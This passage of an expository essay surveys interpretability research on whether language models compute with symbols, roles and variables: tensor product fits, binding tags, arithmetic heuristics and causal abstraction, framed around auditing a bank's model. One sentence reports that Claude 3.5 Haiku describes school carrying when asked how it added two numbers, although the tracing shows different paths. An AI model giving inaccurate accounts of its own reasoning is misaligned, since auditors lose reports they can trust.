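Arithmetic was the exception. In a similar preliminary test with two pairs that had not been used to fit the equation, it was right 43 percent of the time for arithmetic, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 94 percent for syllogisms and at or near 100 percent for the other four tasks. GPT-OSS may store something like "3 as the first number" as a unit, or ten digits may be too few to fit the general pattern once some are missing from each position. The edits to numbers worked well, but they used pairs that had been used to fit the equation.

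These tests withheld pairs only from the equation. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included "scientist" as a subject many times. The results are therefore compatible with the suggestion that networks develop compositional codes only for combinations in their training data, and they don't show how GPT-OSS would represent a new combination.

### A tidier code than the real one

McCoy and colleagues consider a result from the complicated sentences most relevant to the old debate. They had trained the decoder on real period vectors. It reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences from real vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 percent from the equation's vectors, even though the equation was only an attempt to imitate the real ones.

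McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real vectors have an imperfect role-and-filler structure. The decoder learned to rely on that structure, and the imperfections caused its mistakes. The equation produces vectors with the same structure but without the imperfections, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes on them. They regard this as evidence for limitivism, because the model only approximates a symbolic structure, but does so closely enough for a decoder to learn it. They also point out that the edits' 90.3 percent accuracy is high but lower than one would expect from a true symbol system.

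The explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the equation in one respect. The equation starts from the actual words of the sentence, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost. For example, the equation's vector can clearly distinguish "sailor" from "senator" even if the model's vector barely does. This is consistent with limitivism, since a vector that barely distinguishes between words is an imperfect code.

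An implementationalist could instead argue that the period's vector may contain an exact code for the sentence plus other information, perhaps about what is likely to come next, and that this extra information may interfere with the decoder. If so, the decoder should do about as well on the real vectors once researchers identify and remove the extra information. The failed edits are also ambiguous, because the researchers may have chosen slightly wrong roles.

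McCoy and colleagues don't say which limit the model is supposed to approach. It could be the limit of more training, larger networks, more precise numbers or less noise. Some of these are testable. If the limit is network size, for example, larger models in the same family should have a smaller gap between the real vectors and the ones the equation gives.

The evidence is harder to reconcile with eliminativism, because if the role-filler account were only a rough summary, it should not have predicted the effects of so many edits. But eliminativists already expect rules to fit well on tasks that reward rule-following, and a short program could do all six of these tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name ordinary language, which is only partly systematic, as an important next step.

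### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER needs people to propose the roles. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where the roles were fairly obvious because they wanted to study how a model stores information, not which information it stores. The roles would rarely be this obvious to an auditor. For example, nobody knows in advance what roles a bank's model uses for a request that refers to last month's rent and an email about a new account. The 2020 version of the method, which learned its own roles, suggests the problem is solvable for small networks.

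A good fit can also suggest that a model distinguishes roles it actually treats alike. If a network uses left-to-right roles, bidirectional roles will also fit it perfectly, because the equation can give "first of three" and "first of four" the same vector. An auditor might use one role for an account that the customer named and another for an account named in an email, get an excellent fit, and conclude that the model distinguishes them, even if it treats them exactly alike. The auditor could check by merging the two roles and seeing whether the fit gets worse. McCoy and colleagues describe this kind of simplification as important but didn't do it, because they wanted to show only that some role-and-filler code fits.

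How the models produce these vectors is also unexplained. Standard networks usually have no operation that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute one. They compare their work to describing a feather's structure without studying how feathers grow. This is a serious gap for an audit, because an accurate description of how a model represents normal requests doesn't tell the auditor what might cause it to represent a request wrongly.

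### An Othello board made from squares and colours

Board games offer another way to look for roles and fillers, because anyone can check the correct position. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. Researchers trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves like "D3, E3". It never saw a board, but it learned to predict which moves were legal. Later work found that simple probes could read the whole position from its vectors. The probes used 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state (empty, the current player's or the opponent's).

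Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these 192 directions were built from a smaller set of parts. Their probe has a vector for each of the 64 squares, which are the roles, and for each of the three states, which are the fillers (they call them colours). It converts the model's vector of 512 numbers into a table B, and scores how well square s matches colour c by calculating

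score = r_sᵀ B f_c

A colour's score for a square is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the matching entries of the square's vector r and the colour's vector f. The probe predicts the colour with the highest score.

The probe was 99 percent accurate with 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probes to about the same size, using a standard method that does not represent squares and colours separately, accuracy fell to 85 percent. They also used the probe to change the colour of a square in the model's vectors, and the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello required.

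These results don't show that OthelloGPT itself combines squares with colours. Edits based on the ordinary probes worked about as well as edits based on the new one. The new probe also has 64 numbers for each square, which is enough to treat every square separately and so can reproduce the ordinary probes.

In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave every combination of a square and a colour its own random artificial vector, so there were no shared parts to find. The new probe still reached 99 percent accuracy. High accuracy is therefore compatible both with a code built from shared parts and with one that has a separate vector for every pair.

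The best evidence for shared structure is how the square vectors are arranged. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60 percent of the squares whose vectors were most similar were neighbours on the board. Distance on the board, measured in rows and columns, explained 54 percent of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24 percent for the random code. The model seems to represent nearby squares in related ways, which a list of 192 unrelated directions would not show.

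Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model uses tensor products. They also note that the split into squares and colours isn't unique, because one can change the square vectors and compensate elsewhere without affecting any score. It would help to run a test like McCoy and colleagues', hiding some combinations, such as the opponent's disc on C4, and seeing whether the probe could still read them.

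### Several methods from one equation

If models store information as fillers bound to roles, this should also explain why other methods for studying models work. Zhang and McCoy derived four such methods from a single fitted equation. They used it on small networks that copied or reversed lists, three language models, and three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. The sentences given to the larger models all had the form "the actor will see the chef".

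The first method is the analogy. In the list networks,

v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0) ≈ v(2 5 7)

because everything cancels except for 2 in first place, 5 in second and 7 in third. When Zhang and McCoy calculated the left side from the networks' real vectors, the closest match was the correct list 99.2 percent of the time. Using the equation to calculate the change from 1 to 5 worked at least as well.

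Probes and unbinding both recover a filler from a vector, so Zhang and McCoy built probes directly from the equation, without training them. For the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the built probes identified the subject 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for trained probes. The gap was larger for ModernBERT, another embedding model, at 89.6 percent for built probes and 99.3 percent for trained ones.

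The built probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. In one list-reversing network, both kinds of probe identified the first number less than 60 percent of the time. Yet the network reversed every list correctly, and its performance stayed almost perfect when the equation's vectors replaced its own. The network had the information in a form that simple probes could not fully decode, so an auditor should not infer from a failed probe that a model lacks the information.

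Zhang and McCoy also used the equation to calculate the weights of a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary had one entry for each word in each role, 159 in all. The entries were good at distinguishing sentences with "actor" as the subject from other sentences, usually better than those of ordinary autoencoders, partly because Zhang and McCoy had specified the concepts in advance.

The last method is activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another. Given "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "linguist". If "actor" replaces "linguist" in the first sentence, but researchers patch in the right vector from the original run, the model may still output "linguist". Zhang and McCoy used the equation to calculate the difference between the two vectors, which made one of the runs unnecessary. Across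 layers and positions, the calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in three language models.

Most of this evidence doesn't specifically favour binding, although having one explanation for four methods is useful. Suppose a model gave each word in each role its own unrelated vector and added these vectors up. The analogies would still work because the same terms would cancel. The patches would still work too, and a dictionary with one entry for each word in each role would describe the code exactly. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy's equation also had enough dimensions to give each of the 159 pairs its own vector.

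Their tests with held-out pairs are better evidence that roles and fillers are separate. For the small networks, the decoder was right 94 percent of the time on lists with at least one pair not used to fit the equation, though only 82 percent of the time for one of the six networks. For the embedding models, the equation explained 95 percent of the variation in vectors for sentences with held-out pairs, compared with 97 percent for sentences without them.

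The equation fitted the language models less closely than the embedding models. It explained only 64 to 74 percent of the variation in the language models' period vectors, even for six-word sentences that all had the same form. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit was worse because nothing in a language model's training specifically requires the period to represent the sentence. The unexplained variation may be irrelevant to the sentence's meaning, but nobody has shown what it contains.

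### What would count against the hypothesis

A poor fit is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because researchers can always say that they chose the wrong roles. McCoy and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018 for the network that fitted no scheme. Smolensky has also developed versions of the theory in which a role holds a weighted blend of several fillers, and these could accommodate many cases that the simple version can't. A failure would be informative only if researchers committed to the roles before they saw the results.

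Failure on hidden pairs is more damaging to the hypothesis. If the equation fits a model's familiar combinations but cannot predict unfamiliar ones, the simplest explanation is that the model has a separate code for each combination. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS is the clearest case so far. The hypothesis would become doubtful if more tasks gave this result, especially tasks with thousands of fillers, where a shortage of examples could not explain the failure.

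The edits could also produce evidence against the hypothesis. If an edit designed for one structure regularly worked on another, the model would not be using the proposed roles. This happened to some extent with relative clauses in GPT-OSS. An equation that assumed a different kind of code and predicted the effects of edits better would be even stronger evidence.

The hypothesis is useful because a few roles combine with many fillers, but ordinary language could require far more roles. In a request like "pay my landlord, same as last month", the right role for "landlord" may depend on earlier payments, the rest of the conversation and what landlords usually are. If researchers had to invent a new role for nearly every such request, the equation might still fit, but each role would have only one or two fillers. The equation would then amount to a list of cases and would no longer explain why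 a model that can represent one request can also represent another.

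## Whether language models compute with variables and rules

McCoy and colleagues showed that GPT-OSS stores a question roughly as fillers in roles, but the model's own weights still computed the answer. Classicists also require a system's processes to respond to the form of what it stores. Two networks could both store "7 + 5" with 7 in the first role and 5 in the second, but one could get 12 from a memorised list of sums while the other applies a procedure that works for any two numbers.

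To tell such networks apart, researchers have to study the steps between the question and the answer. Many look for variables, which are placeholders that can stand for anything, like P in the rule that turns "P and Q" into P. A network computes with variables if the same steps work whatever fills the placeholder.

### A transformer built from rules

It is at least possible for a transformer to compute in this way. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer that infers a template from a single example and applies it to new material. The example might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the right continuation is then "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The task also includes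 templates made of random symbols, for which knowing English is no help.

The researchers wrote the procedure as a list of simple rules. Each rule writes a value into one variable if certain other variables have certain values. A compiler then turned the rules into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers know what every connection does. They also showed that their rule language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform.

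This transformer implements a symbol system exactly, as implementationalists say a systematic network must. But nobody trained it, and Smolensky and colleagues say they do not address how trained models perform such tasks. Their design also replaces ordinary attention, which mixes information from many tokens, with all-or-nothing attention.

Ordinary attention differs from all-or-nothing attention in degree. It gives each token a score, and the weights depend exponentially on the scores. If one of two tokens scores 2 higher than the other, it gets 88 percent of the weight, and if it scores 10 higher, it gets more than 99.99 percent. A trained transformer could therefore come arbitrarily close to all-or-nothing attention by learning larger differences between scores. All-or-nothing attention would give limitivists a definite limit to look for, which the work on GPT-OSS did not.

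### Variables in a pattern of words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in a trained model, Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete sequences of three words and the start of a third, as in this made-up example:

- cat fog cat
- pen sun pen
- jar elm

These sequences follow the rule ABA, so the next word should be "jar". In other prompts the rule was ABB, as in "cat fog fog". The researchers chose the words at random so that their meanings would not help predict the answer. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

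Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads that seem to solve the task in stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each complete sequence with the first two. They pass on mainly the position of the matching word, so "cat" and "pen" both get a code that means something like "A".
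2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these codes to predict that the next item will be another A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that is A in the unfinished sequence, which is "jar".

The researchers tested this account by copying activations into this kind of prompt from a second one, such as "fog cat cat", "sun pen pen", "elm jar". The second prompt follows ABB, but its complete sequences end in the same words as before, and its correct answer is also "jar". If the copied activations contain only information about words, the answer should stay the same. If they contain the variable B, the model should apply ABB to "jar elm" and answer "elm", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the outputs of the first two groups of heads pushed the model towards "elm".

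The model also depended on these heads. When the researchers disabled the most important ones in any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all heads were disabled.

The middle stage differs from the copying done by induction heads, an already known type of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. How strongly a head behaved like an induction head was barely correlated with its role in Yang and colleagues' task (0.13).

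This is good evidence that a large language model can process words according to their place in a pattern. Yang and colleagues see it as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn. But they also found that the codes for A and B contain traces of the particular words, and concluded that the model probably carries out the three stages only approximately. That favours limitivism, though an implementationalist could reply that later heads may not use the traces. Researchers could test this by altering only the traces and seeing whether the answers change. Studying the 5 percent of prompts that the model got wrong would also help, since most of the analysis covered prompts that it got right.

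### What makes a network learn variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task with one complete sequence per prompt. They calculated the average difference between a network's vectors for the third word under ABA and under ABB, then used it to change the rule in new prompts without changing any words. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gave the answer the other rule requires.

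| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 rules | close to 100% |

Accuracy alone would not have revealed all these differences. The networks trained on 100 words and two rules also solved new examples, even though changing the supposed variable rarely changed their answers.

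In another experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When this was true of every word, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near zero, but accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed near perfect. The networks could have achieved that accuracy by learning which words were As. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained on a small vocabulary failed, while those trained on a larger one still succeeded.

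The mechanism could also change after accuracy stopped improving. Networks with small vocabularies had low flip rates when they first mastered the task, but these rose sharply with much more training. An auditor could therefore find variables in a later version of a model but not in an earlier one with the same test score.

A network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five training runs. This result bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that one could just as easily wire up an unsystematic network. The same design can indeed end up with or without something like variables, but in these experiments varied training data reliably produced them. Chalmers had argued that the relevant question was what normal development produces, and these results are early evidence on that question for artificial networks.

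The flip rate is a weaker test than the word "symbolic" suggests, because a simple switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second word" would pass it. The small transformers solved the last part of the task differently from Llama3-70B, even though "repeat the word that plays role A" describes what both kinds of model do. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two words of the unfinished sequence in separate parts of a vector and, when the rule was ABA, rotated those parts so that the right word ended up where the final layers could use it.

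### Following a chain of assignments

A simple switch could not solve the task in Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* A short version of one of their programs might be:

- m = 4
- r = 7
- t = m
- c = t

If the program then queries c, the answer is 4, because c refers to t, t refers to m, and m is 4. The programs in the experiment had 17 lines, with chains of one to four steps and other assignments as distractions. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 of these programs.

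The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a digit and was right about 12 percent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, mainly because it gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top. Finally, its accuracy rose above 99.9 percent on programs it had not seen.

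To trace how the trained network found its answers, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the resulting vectors into the original run, one location at a time. In the example, the value would travel from the 4 to the m in "t = m", then to the t in "c = t", and then to the question. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, so the network seems to reuse an operation. The researchers also found that separate parts of the vectors represent numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for swapping only the name part.

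The network kept using the shortcut, however. When the answer was on the first line, its early layers usually sent that number straight to the end. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only when the shortcut would have been wrong. The rule "follow the assignments" therefore predicts nearly every answer but does not describe how the network gets all of them.

The number of steps the network can follow is probably also limited. Each step took roughly one layer, the network had twelve layers, and Wu and colleagues tested no more than four steps. In four-step programs, their method could trace the number only partway along the chain. The classical rule "replace the variable with its value and repeat" has no such limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can get more memory only by becoming a different network, and adding layers would be an example. A language model that writes out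 its intermediate steps can instead use its own text as memory, as a Turing machine uses its tape.

### Tags, positions and pointers

To understand a text, a model has to keep track of which facts belong to whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this using short passages, such as one that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. It proposes that a model adds matching tags to its vectors for Alice and France, and a different pair of matching tags to those for Bob and Thailand. The model would then find where Bob lives by looking up the country whose tag matches his. The tags carry no information except which vectors belong together.

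Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on the two countries in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The model then connected each person with the wrong country, so its accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Also swapping the tags on the names restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags taken from tasks about coloured shapes or fruit gave 71 and 80 percent accuracy on countries, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

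This is a neat solution to the binding problem, but it makes auditing harder. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that such tags encode information by reference, so a tag may have no meaning in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. An auditor searching the vectors for recognisable concepts could miss the only thing connecting a customer to an account.

The tags were not the whole explanation. Feng and Steinhardt themselves found a question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism, and their passages contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to twenty groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers had mostly concluded that models find an answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that list what four people love and then ask about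 one of them:

| Part of the prompt | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Just before the model retrieved its answer to the first question, they replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the second prompt. The new answer shows what that vector contained:

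| Mechanism | Content of the copied vector | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Look in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Look for what goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Look for the word "pie" | pie |

The models used all three mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism helps with questions like "Who loves tea?" Because "tea" comes after "Tim", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about the tea, so the model needs another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim".

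Position was reliable only near the ends of a list. In the middle of a list of twenty, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many others came from nearby positions. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula that gives each possible answer i a score:

score(i) = w_P × N(i; p, σ) + w_L × [i = l] + w_R × [i = r]

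Here p, l and r are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w determine how much each mechanism counts. For a small Gemma model, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. Using the positional mechanism alone gave a similarity of 0.44, worse than giving every answer the same probability.

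This result fits limitivism better than any other in this section. Each of the three lookups is easy to state as a symbolic rule, but the model weighs them against each other numerically, and a theory of that weighing predicts where the errors occur. In an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so the mixture is visible only when their answers differ. If the bank's model chooses among twenty payees in a list, an auditor should look first for payments to the neighbour of the right payee, especially in the middle of the list. Long documents could make this worse. Inserting 10,000 tokens of filler text left almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first item.

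### Subtraction by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", even though arithmetic has exact rules that children learn at school. They examined four models on problems with two numbers and one operation, such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token.

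A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. The multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time, then produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 of the units, or neurons, in each of the later layers account for most of this computation. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Suppose a second neuron makes answers that end in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for answers between 140 and 165. The answer to 226 − 68, 158, is the only number that all three make more likely, though none of them calculates the subtraction.

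Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from an initial 95 percent, and usually affected other problems less. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons with other patterns.

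The patterns describe the neurons only approximately. A neuron counted as a match if its activity overlapped with the pattern by more than 60 percent, so one labelled "the first number is even" may not respond to many even numbers. The list of patterns also does not show which problems the model will get wrong. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer a little less strongly.

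This is the best evidence here for eliminativism. An auditor who described Llama3-8B as borrowing and carrying digits would predict most of its answers correctly but be wrong about how it computes them. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. All four models are also old now, and newer ones may use better methods.

Networks trained only on arithmetic can learn tidier methods for it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction.

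### One addition along two paths

Heuristics can also work together in a more orderly way. Researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths in parallel and then combines their results:

| Path | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | About 36 and about 60 | Near 92 |
| Exact | Last digits 6 and 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Both together | Near 92 and ends in 5 | 95 |

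Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. The tracing uses a simplified stand-in for the model and misses some of its computation, so other paths may also contribute.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one way a network can get the last digit exactly. They studied three other models and found that each represents numbers along a helix, a corkscrew shape that combines steady growth with repeating cycles. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, one cycle has a length of 10 and tracks the last digit, while another has a length of 2 and separates odd numbers from even ones.

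The cycle of length 10 works like a dial with ten marks, one for each last digit, spaced 36 degrees apart. The number 36 falls on the mark for 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 falls on the mark for 9, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. When the researchers changed a model's activations to represent a different number on the helix, the model's answer changed too.

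This account may overlap with the bag of heuristics. For example, a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to the dial. Nikankin and colleagues think such cycles are real but explain only part of how models do arithmetic.

### Whether a bag of heuristics is a program

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a short symbolic program:

1. Estimate the sum.
2. Find the last digit of the sum exactly.
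3. Answer with the number nearest to the estimate that has this last digit.

Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the program always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. In the example it was off by 3. An auditor could check the second step for all 100 pairs of digits and would then only have to prove that the estimate is always off by less than 5. A combination of heuristics can therefore be as trustworthy as the school method. But the third step is a guess about how the model combines its paths, so the auditor would have to test it by changing each path's result separately.

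One can also write Llama3-8B's heuristics as a program that adds up the active neurons' support for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Each line would be readable, but each operation would need about 3,200 lines, each with its own numerical strength, and about 9 percent of them would fit no known pattern. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model correctly adds two numbers up to 1,000 could just run it on all of the roughly one million pairs.

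Implementationalists expect a program of classical rules, which work the same way whatever values fill their variables, but the heuristics depend on which numbers are in the problem. Being able to write a symbolic program for a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with variables. The evidence is much stronger if the same few lines also work for values the auditor did not use when writing the program.

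Grammar seems to fall between these cases. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, but that these mechanisms still depend on how frequent words and constructions are. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that this may be because networks learn variables when their training data are too varied for shortcuts to work, and rely on shortcuts otherwise. Wu and colleagues' transformer used variables and shortcuts at the same time.

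If this is right, the bank's model could have both a general mechanism for finding the account a customer named and a shortcut, such as using the first account mentioned in the conversation. Tests in which the first account is usually the right one would not reveal the shortcut. An auditor would need to test requests in which the first account is wrong and check whether the general mechanism overrides the shortcut every time.

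## When a symbolic description is faithful to the network

An auditor who thinks the bank's model has a general mechanism for finding the named account must still check that the mechanism exists. Fodor and McLaughlin raised an early version of this problem when they objected that the constituents of a tensor product can be recovered mathematically but never occur in the network. Interpretability researchers now test claims about mechanisms with causal interventions, like those on GPT-OSS and Llama3-70B.

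Causal abstraction is a general theory of what such tests have to show. It has also helped researchers find wrong descriptions that pass them.

### Swapping one step of a sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might compute (a + b) + c by adding a and b first. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher takes three steps:

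1. Write the hypothesis as a small symbolic model, in which a variable S holds a + b and the output is S + c.
2. Propose a place in the network where S might be.
3. Swap S between two runs of the symbolic model, make the matching swap in the network, and compare the outputs.

S is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the 3 with the 9 in the first run changes the symbolic model's output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the matching change in the network by copying the vector at the proposed place from the second run into the first. If that vector holds S, the network should also output 12.

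The symbolic model is an abstraction of the network if the outputs match for every such swap. With single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs, and a computer can check them all. For language, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share for which the outputs match.

One match proves little, because other hypotheses may predict the same output. Here are the outputs that the network would give for (1, 2, 3) after a swap:

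| What the copied vector holds | Copied from (4, 5, 6) | Copied from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Only the second pair of inputs can distinguish a + b from b + c, so an auditor needs to choose swaps for which the rival hypotheses predict different results.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences, for example "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their symbolic model compares matching phrases and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88 percent of the test pairs right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree. A recurrent network got 46 percent right and showed no such structure.

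### Maps between vectors and variables

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so there may be no single place to swap. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the network's vector, swap part of the result, and then reverse the function. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map to make the swaps have the predicted effects.

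Suppose one unit holds a + b + c, another holds a + b − c, and the network outputs the first. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the two units hold (6, 0) and (15, 3). Half the sum of the units is a + b, and half their difference is c, so a simple map turns these vectors into (3, 3) and (9, 6). Replacing the first number of the first vector with the first number of the second gives (9, 3), and reversing the map gives (12, 6). The output is therefore 12, which matches the predicted 4 + 5 + 3. The same method works for every pair of inputs.

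It isn't clear that this network adds a and b first. Its first unit already contains the answer, and nothing uses the second. But in the map's coordinates, the same network holds a + b in one place and c in another, and adds them. We can't tell from the swaps which description is better, and this problem gets much worse with more complicated maps.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

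- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different vectors.
- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. The researchers show, for instance, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second if its numbers have unlimited precision.

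The theorem holds because a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself. Since every input has its own vector, the map can recover the input from the vector and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can output a vector that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

In experiments, the researchers found such maps even for networks that cannot do the task. They used sentences like "Ann and Bill went to the bank. Bill gave the form to", where the next word should be "Ann". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map gave perfect results on untrained models of every size with random weights.

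The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma, because linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but unrestricted maps can find any algorithm.

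Implementationalism, as discussed earlier, predicts that a systematic language model has an exact translation into symbols and rules. But the theorem shows that, with unrestricted maps, every network that meets its conditions has such a translation, including a network that works like a lookup table. The prediction is therefore informative only if it also limits how complicated the translation may be.

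### Limiting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend this restriction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* on the grounds that later parts of the network can probably read information easily if a linear map can extract it. They describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched within both pairs or differed within both. Researchers found no variables for the two relations in individual units, but rotating the vectors was enough to reveal them.

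But some networks store information nonlinearly. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. A symbol then has the same direction at every position, so a linear map can't separate one occurrence from another. An auditor who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network had no variables for positions.

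Another reply is to require the description to work on new cases. Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that naive definitions of implementing a computation are so loose that they are trivial. (Vegner and colleagues note a similar weakness in the principle of compositionality unless a theory specifies its syntax and semantics.) Geiger and colleagues accept that a network matched by a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

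The nonlinear maps failed a test of this kind when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others. DISCOVER similarly tests its equation on held-out pairs. This reply seems the most useful for audits, because an auditor always has to rely on a description beyond the cases examined. But the test's value depends on which new cases are chosen, since a map that works on new names might still fail on a new sentence form.

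Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are very hard to find in practice. The experiments supported this for one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, but not for the task with names, so the difficulty of training a map is not a reliable safeguard.

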